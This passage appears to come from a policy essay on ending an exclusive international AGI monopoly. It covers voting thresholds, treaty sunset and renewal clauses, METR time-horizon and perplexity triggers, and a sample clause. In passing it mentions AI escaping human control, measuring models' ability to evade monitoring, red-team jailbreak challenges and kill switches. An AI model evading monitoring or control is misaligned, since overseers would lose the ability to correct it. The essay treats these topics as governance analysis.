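The deadline also applies only to the interim terms, so the definitive arrangements could create another monopoly, just as Intelsat's permanent agreement kept the aim of a single global system. The draft has no provision for members missing the deadline. Intelsat's members missed theirs by three years, and the interim terms continued. A court or a committee of lawyers could read MacAskill's clause as allowing the same, which would make 2045 only a target. The draft could settle this with one more sentence stating whether the ban on members' own training lapses or continues if there is no new agreement.

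MacAskill calls the specifics "almost certainly off-base", and Forethought does not plan to continue the work. The gaps are normal for an early sketch, but they are in the part of the treaty that governments would dispute most.

### What 52 per cent of the votes can block

In MacAskill's project, members' votes would depend on how much they invest. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founding members 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that keep to the limit, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Major decisions, including treaty amendments, would need two-thirds of the votes.

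Suppose that all the equity carries votes, that extending or ending the monopoly is a major decision, and that the United States disagrees with everyone else:

| Default | United States wants to continue | United States wants to end |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly ends unless members renew it | Ends, because 52% is too few to renew | Ends, because the others' 48% is too few to renew |
| Monopoly continues unless members end it | Continues, because the others' 48% is too few to end it | Continues, because 52% is too few to end it |

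In all four cases, the side that favours the default could get its way. The United States alone could block a renewal if the monopoly expired by default, or an ending if it continued by default. The other members could do the same if they voted together. To overcome the default, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote. The eight other founders together would bring it to 67 per cent, which is just enough, so losing even one of them would probably leave it short unless it found votes elsewhere.

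Under MacAskill's summary of the plan, but not the draft treaty, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Any four of the nine founders could then block a decision, however few votes they held, which would make the default even harder to overcome.

The draft treaty lets companies buy equity but not vote with it, which could remove these limits on the United States. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent, only 77 points of equity would carry votes. The United States would then hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could pass a major decision alone. Its share would fall back below two-thirds only if other countries bought more than one of those 23 points. This assumes that shares without votes are excluded from the total, which the draft leaves open. A cap on any one member's votes, like the 40 per cent cap in Intelsat's permanent agreement,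 would prevent the United States from passing major decisions alone.

The United States would have a simple majority from the start, which may be enough for some decisions that affect the length or breadth of the monopoly. The list of major decisions does not include appointing the expert committee or changing the 10²⁷ limit. An American government could prolong the monopoly by choosing cautious experts, who would start the five-year clock late, though the 2045 date would cap how much time this added. It could also end the monopoly early by raising the 10²⁷ limit until it no longer restricted anyone.

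### Finke's five years to agree on conditions

Lennart Finke proposes a cap on computation that binds everyone, with no exclusive developer, but the plan contains the most careful discussion of how such a treaty should end. Finke judges possible endings by four criteria, in order of importance: accuracy (whether the ending tracks the real danger), preservation of sovereignty (whether states keep a way out), verifiability (whether everyone can tell that the time has come) and precedent (whether earlier treaties have used it successfully).

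| Way of easing or ending the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
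| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties agree later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and some look generous. Finke rates the absence of incidents as medium in accuracy, but also notes that somebody could stage incidents to keep the limits in place. A period without incidents under the limits would also be weak evidence that AI would stay safe without them.

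No option does well on every criterion, so Finke combines several. The limits would last five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for easing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. Any state could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

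Under Finke's opening rule, the agreement ends after five years, so it presumably expires if the parties agree on nothing. If every party had to consent, a state that wanted to resume development could reject all the proposed conditions and wait for the agreement to expire. States that feared a lapse might then accept weak conditions, as Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of parties approve the conditions instead, which would help only if the group did not include the state that wanted to resume development.

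Finke warns that a fixed end date would attract lobbying, and that developers confident the limits would lapse could use the five years to prepare for a larger effort. A company might, for example, build data centres in year four and start a huge training run the day after the limits ended.

Creating a global AI project is one of Finke's possible conditions for easing the cap. Everyone outside the project would stay under the original limits, so meeting this condition would turn a general cap into an exclusive right for the project. Somebody would then have to decide when that monopoly ended. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could also keep the cap in place by staying out.

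### Two plans with no developer

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose that the United States and China lead an effort to halt the race altogether. The halt would have no fixed end date, and withdrawing would require twelve months' notice. They think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might also be too short, because nobody knows how long it will take to make very capable AI reliably do what people intend.

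They suggest conditions for lifting the halt, including a research field with years of success at such problems, good controls on misuse, and a global AI project under international monitoring, but they leave the details open. An unlimited halt also differs from a permanent monopoly because no member would earn money from the forbidden technology and lobby to keep others out.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, shows how a treaty can last indefinitely while its restrictions change. A single objection would defeat an amendment, but a majority of a fifteen-member council could change the limits on computation. A state that left in order to build superintelligence would gain little, because it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other states could still sabotage or attack its facilities if it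 went ahead.

The summary of another plan, *A Narrow Path*, gives 20 years as the period for which its measures should succeed in preventing superintelligence. The measures would not necessarily lapse after that, although *Local Detours on A Narrow Path* describes the plan's first phase as a 20-year moratorium.

### Why members would probably renew

About nine in ten state agencies outside Ohio survived their sunset reviews. That rate can't be applied to an AGI monopoly, since a board that licenses barbers has little in common with the only developer of the world's most powerful technology. But some of the reasons the agencies survived would also help the monopoly survive, and they would probably be stronger.

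Under MacAskill's plan, the developer would be very rich and would share its money with the states that voted on its future. If it made a profit of $500 billion a year, a country with 2 per cent of the equity would receive $10 billion a year, and probably less once rivals could compete. The East India Company had to negotiate a price for each extension, whereas this developer would pay its voters every year without negotiation.

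The developer would also control the evidence. The FCC had a similar problem with the Bell System, but it could learn something from companies like MCI. Under a ban like MAGIC's, it would be illegal for an outsider to train a comparable model, so no outsider could build a safety record. Challengers for American television licences were in much the same position. Members who wanted a second opinion would need to let outside experts examine the developer's models long before the vote.

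Members might also renew the monopoly on poor terms because they fear that ending it could start the race they had set it up to prevent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models when states would prefer a moratorium to racing, cites the objection that each state has a reason to defect even if all would be better off stopping together.

The developer might become too powerful to dismiss. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, and recommends an "explicitly interim and time-bound arrangement" partly for that reason. But an end date only helps if members can still enforce it. MacAskill's deadline may fall up to five years after AGI. By then, the project, or the country that dominated it, would have had time to use its advantage. Members would have more bargaining power if they settled the permanent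 terms before AGI arrived, though they would know less about what they were governing.

MacAskill's plan includes physical safeguards against the United States taking over. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* also proposes collective off-switches for states. Such switches could stop a developer that refused to obey its members, but they would not end its exclusive right, because a member that shut down the project would still be banned from training its own models.

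### Why the monopoly might end anyway

A state that leaves a treaty can still build a data centre, whereas a company that loses a contest for a television licence cannot broadcast. Finke chose a notice period of four months because the fastest-built large AI data centre took about that long. He estimates that the United States is only about seven months ahead of China. MacAskill would invite China to join but not as a founder, so the project could have a serious rival from the start.

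The members might want their own programmes too. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) urges mid-sized economies to build advanced AI together, arguing that a country relying on American or Chinese systems could lose access to them or have its data stolen. The partnership would compete with the leading developers, so it would have no exclusive right that could expire. But the argument would apply equally to a country relying on an international project in which the United States had 52 per cent of the votes. Germany is a founding member in MacAskill's draft, and its Jupiter supercomputer is among the resources the *Blueprint* would pool.

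Abecassis and colleagues estimate that by 2028 the most expensive training run will cost about $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster about $21 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. But they estimate that the European Union has only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against about 75 per cent for the United States. The threat to leave is therefore credible for some members, and would be more so if they were allowed to keep their skills and equipment during the monopoly.

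Theft could end the monopoly faster than any vote, because anyone who copies a finished model can run it without repeating the training. Hausenloy and colleagues would keep MAGIC's computers off the internet and watch its scientists closely. They point out that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret although 130,000 people worked on it. But Soviet spies worked inside the project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

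The renewal rate would not reflect any of these events. Members could renew the exclusive right every ten years while a former member and a thief both trained their own models. Similarly, the owners of the first Charles River bridge still held their charter after the competing Warren Bridge opened.

### The closest precedents

The earlier cases differ mainly in whether outsiders could grow stronger while the arrangement lasted, and in what its end would have cost the people deciding:

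| Case | Could outsiders grow stronger? | Cost of ending it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, 1709–1793 | Slowly, in other trades | Large loans to repay, and nobody ready to replace it | Renewed each time |
| Intelsat's interim terms | Yes, as they learned to build satellites | Small, since the service would go on | Replaced, three years late |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1995 | Not without breaking or leaving the treaty | A possible spread of nuclear weapons | Extended indefinitely |
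| American television stations | Hardly, without a frequency | Small | Almost always renewed |

MacAskill's project resembles Intelsat most in its form, with weighted votes and interim terms that favour the United States, but its smaller members would be worse off than Intelsat's. European countries could learn to make satellites while Intelsat's terms were in force, whereas members of an AGI project would have promised not to train frontier models without approval. The better the ban worked, the less they would catch up and the weaker they would be when it was time to negotiate.

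The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest match for the incentives around a monopoly that exists because of danger. Its members feared a lapse more than they disliked the nuclear powers' privileges. The East India Company, by contrast, earned money from its monopoly and paid the government to extend it. An AGI developer could benefit from both the fear of a lapse and the money to pay for an extension. Television licences are a poorer guide, because viewers get a different station when one loses its licence and face no new danger.

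These comparisons suggest that members would probably extend an AGI monopoly at the first deadline if the developer was still ahead and no major country had left. Any percentage would be unreliable, because the cases are few and none involved a holder that might become more powerful than the governments that created it. Extension should be much less likely if a capable rival is already working outside the treaty by the deadline, because renewal would no longer keep the technology in one place.

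## Calendar dates against capability measures for exclusive AI development

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the parties to a treaty can't know when they sign it what AI will be able to do by then. A capability trigger tracks AI progress more closely, provided someone can measure that progress and the other parties trust the measurement.

### How far AI could move in five years

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely used measure of their progress called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using tasks largely from software. The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,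 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over a term of *T* months it grows by a factor of

> 2^(*T*/*d*)

| Length of the exclusive right | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 100-fold | 11-fold |
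| 5 years | 100,000-fold | 380-fold |

Five years at the faster pace is about 17 doublings, which would take models from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a person some 1,400 years. The slower pace is close to the record for 2019 to 2025, when the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). At that pace, a five-year right would end with models completing tasks that take a person about five years, though the treaty would expire on the same date in both cases.

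The calculation also gives the time needed to reach a set capability level. Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9 months at the faster pace and 18 at the slower one.

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody could time a person on a 1,400-year task, so the measure would lose most of its meaning long before then. The pace could also change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, probably in large part because AI now does some of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts the speed-up but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

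A monopoly would change the pace of development again, but it could either slow it or speed it up. The project MacAskill describes for Forethought could pause for months, but it would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill expects those runs to speed up development and would accept an earlier AGI in return for more control over it.

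### Tests that wear out

A capability trigger needs a definition, and the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract showed that a definition in words leaves a lot of room for argument. A number such as 167 hours is less exact than it looks, because it depends on how long people took to do the same tasks, and METR has few timings for the longest ones.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for this. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were much less stable. If METR's human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move the date of a trigger by more than four months either way at the faster pace, and by more than eight at the slower pace. The measure is therefore better at showing how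 fast AI is improving than at showing when it passed a given level, which is what a trigger depends on.

Equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasts of when a trigger will fire can be wrong for this reason alone.

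Capability estimates also become less precise as models solve more of the test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, but the model had solved so much of the test that the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66. That interval covers thirteen months of progress at the faster pace. If a treaty had ended a monopoly at 24 hours, nobody could have determined from this estimate whether the monopoly was over, because 24 hours falls within the interval.

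Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that forecast much too low. METR then added harder tasks, and on the new set the best public models reached 27 hours in November, close to the January forecast. A treaty would have to specify the set of tasks as well as the number of hours, and someone would have to approve each new set.

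New tasks take time to prepare. Timing two people on each of fifty month-long tasks would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years for one person. An international AGI project could easily hire enough people to do this, but its testers would have to start well before the tasks were needed.

The choice of subject also matters, because a trigger based on programming and mathematics could fire while AI is still poor at choosing what to research. In its November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, for which it had less data. Answers in programming and mathematics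 are easy to check automatically, which makes it easier to train and test models on those subjects.

### When the holder controls the score

The holder of an AI monopoly would want the trigger to fire late, and it would have more ways to delay it than the bridge company had with its toll accounts. Suppose its right ends when its models reach 167 hours on the test, and they are now at 150. It could stop improving them on the kinds of task the test covers and work on biology or persuasion instead. It could also run the test with a small computing budget, or keep its best model for internal use and submit an older one. Some members might welcome slower progress in software, but the developer would have made that choice for them.

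It would also control most of the evidence. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on the missing material. That is far more than most companies allow, but readers have to take the central findings largely on trust.

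A developer with no lawful rivals would have a weaker case for commercial secrecy. It could still argue, with some justification, that it needs secrecy to protect against thieves and countries outside the treaty. A reasonable compromise would be to give all the information to a few inspectors from member states and publish a summary.

### Reaching a capability and being ready for it

There are two kinds of condition that could end an AI monopoly, and people often discuss them as if they were one. The first is that AI has reached some level of ability. The second is that people can handle AI at that level safely. Suppose one treaty ends the monopoly on the first condition and another on the second:

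| Situation | Ends when AI reaches the level | Ends when outsiders are prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI, poor safeguards | Monopoly ends | Monopoly continues |
| Less capable AI, good safeguards | Monopoly continues | Monopoly ends |

The two treaties do the opposite in both rows. If the monopoly exists because AI is dangerous, the treaty with the capability trigger opens the field to everyone at the worst moment. The one good argument for this trigger is that a sole developer also becomes more powerful as its models improve, and members may want to end its privileges while they still can. That is a reason to make members decide whether to end those privileges once AI reaches a certain level, but it doesn't follow that everyone else should then be free to build it.

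Preparedness is the harder of the two to measure. In one candidate test that Finke discusses, paid testers try to make a model produce harmful output. In one such trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours on ten test cases and broke many of them, but no single tester broke all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke all ten within five days. The same system could pass or fail depending on who was allowed to attack it and for how long, so a treaty would have to specify both.

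Other conditions Finke considers include a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements and a full explanation of its outputs using concepts that people understand. Either would be stronger evidence than a failed attack. Many AI developers treat such a proof as unattainable, and researchers have not agreed on a precise test for such an explanation.

### The dispute over perplexity

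In late 2026 the two leading American AI companies argued publicly over which number to use. Their proposed limits would apply to all developers and create no monopoly, but an expiry clause for exclusive rights could use the same measures.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a better model scores lower. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical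 probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model at 0.76.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that passing each limit require proof of adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not give a number for this limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In the terms of the table above, they would use capability to stop development and preparedness to restart it, which is the right way to assign the two measures when a technology is dangerous.

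The limits on computation in MAGIC and similar plans become less strict as algorithms improve, because the same amount of computation can train a more capable model. A limit on perplexity would account for those improvements, at least in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes these drawbacks.

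Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

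A developer can also easily manipulate the figure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. A limit on the first stage would push companies to do more of the second, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds from the same exchange that companies could use a pause to find better training methods, so capabilities might jump when it ends.

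Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but Mowshowitz (2026) made the first objection four days earlier, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, while welcoming the proposal. OpenAI's chart shows little change in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. Mowshowitz also points out that scores from different companies aren't comparable, because each company divides text into pieces differently and trains on different data.

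These faults would be worse in an expiry clause. If a monopoly ended when the developer's loss fell below 0.7, the developer could stop improving the first stage of training, improve its models through reinforcement learning instead, and keep its exclusive right indefinitely. It would also be hard to justify the choice of 0.7. After OpenAI published its chart, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

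Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together, these measures would be harder to evade than loss alone, but they are less exact, and the developer would produce most of the data for all of them.

### Combining dates and conditions

The usual fix for a condition trigger is to add a backstop date, as Massachusetts did for the Warren Bridge. MacAskill's 2045 date is also a backstop, though a distant one. A backstop limits how long a holder can gain by hiding progress or making none. It does not help if AI advances faster than the drafters expected, because the important decisions will have been made before the date arrives.

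Short terms deal better with fast progress. To limit the horizon's growth within one term to about tenfold, the term would have to last about one year at the faster pace and just under two at the slower. But reviews also take time. A full American antidumping review can take 360 days, long enough for the horizon to grow about tenfold at the faster pace.

Using several measures at once makes manipulation harder, but the error rates depend heavily on how the measures are combined. Suppose three safety tests each wrongly pass 10 per cent of unprepared developers and wrongly fail 10 per cent of prepared ones. If a developer must pass all three, only 0.1 per cent of the unprepared pass, but 27 per cent of the prepared fail. If two passes out of three are enough, both error rates are 2.8 per cent. These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent, which is optimistic because one trick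 may work on all three.

The best rule therefore depends on what it triggers. A needless vote does little harm, so meeting any one measure should be enough to call a vote. Letting an unprepared developer train very powerful AI could do great harm, so the stricter rule is better there, even though it turns away some good developers.

### A sample clause

The following clause combines these devices for a treaty with one exclusive AGI developer and a limit on everyone else's training runs:

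> 1. The developer's exclusive right lasts two years. Members may renew it for two years at a time with two-thirds of the votes. It ends ten years after this treaty takes effect, whatever the members decide.

> 2. Inspectors whom the developer neither appoints nor pays test its models every three months. If the models exceed the level set in the annex for task length, acceleration of AI research or ability to evade monitoring, members vote within 90 days on a new term. If they do not renew the right, it ends. Each renewal sets new levels.

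> 3. The right ends early if two outside developers pass every part of the inspectors' safety test.

> 4. After the right ends, nobody, including the former holder, may train a model above the limit without first passing the same test.

Suppose that the models start at 27 hours, that the annex sets the level for length of task at 167 hours, and that neither of the other measures gives an earlier warning. The table compares the clause with a five-year date and with a bare trigger at 167 hours:

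| Progress | Five-year date alone | 167-hour trigger alone | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (doubles every 3.6 months) | Ends in year 5, after 100,000-fold growth | Ends after about 9 months, ready or not | Early vote by month 15 |
| Slow (doubles every 7 months) | Ends in year 5, after 380-fold growth | Ends after about 18 months, ready or not | Vote by month 24, when one is due anyway |
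| Stalled below 167 hours | Ends in year 5 | Never ends | Vote every two years, and ends by year 10 |

The clause works worst when progress is fast. The models pass 167 hours in the tenth month, the inspectors find out in the twelfth, and the members may take until the fifteenth to vote. By then the horizon is about 485 hours, nearly three times the trigger level. For the vote to happen before the models reach 167 hours, the annex would have to set the trigger at about 53 hours. Drafters who choose a level because it marks the start of some danger should set the trigger well below it.

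If progress is slow, the capability trigger adds nothing because the ordinary vote is due at the same time. The members lose only the money they spent on the tests.

If progress stalled, the inspectors would find it hard to tell whether the technology had stopped improving or the developer had stopped trying. They wouldn't need to know which, because the regular votes and the ten-year limit apply in either case. A real stall would also give outsiders time to learn safe methods, which makes the third paragraph more likely to end the right early. But outsiders could not have trained a model above the limit, so they would have to take the test with smaller models, or with the developer's own models under supervision. The inspectors would then have to judge whether those methods would work on a model the outsiders had not yet built.

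The fourth paragraph is meant to keep members from renewing on poor terms just to avoid a race. If a renewal vote fails, the developer loses its privilege but the safety rule stays in force. A government that wanted a race would therefore gain little from blocking renewal unless it also left the treaty.

The safety rule has no end date, though, and it gives the inspectors much of the power. The former holder, with years of practice and the only large models, might also be the only developer able to pass inspection for some time. Its monopoly would then continue in practice after the legal right ended, much as American broadcasters kept their frequencies when their licences ran out. Members could reduce that advantage by making the developer teach its safety methods to outsiders while it still holds the exclusive right.
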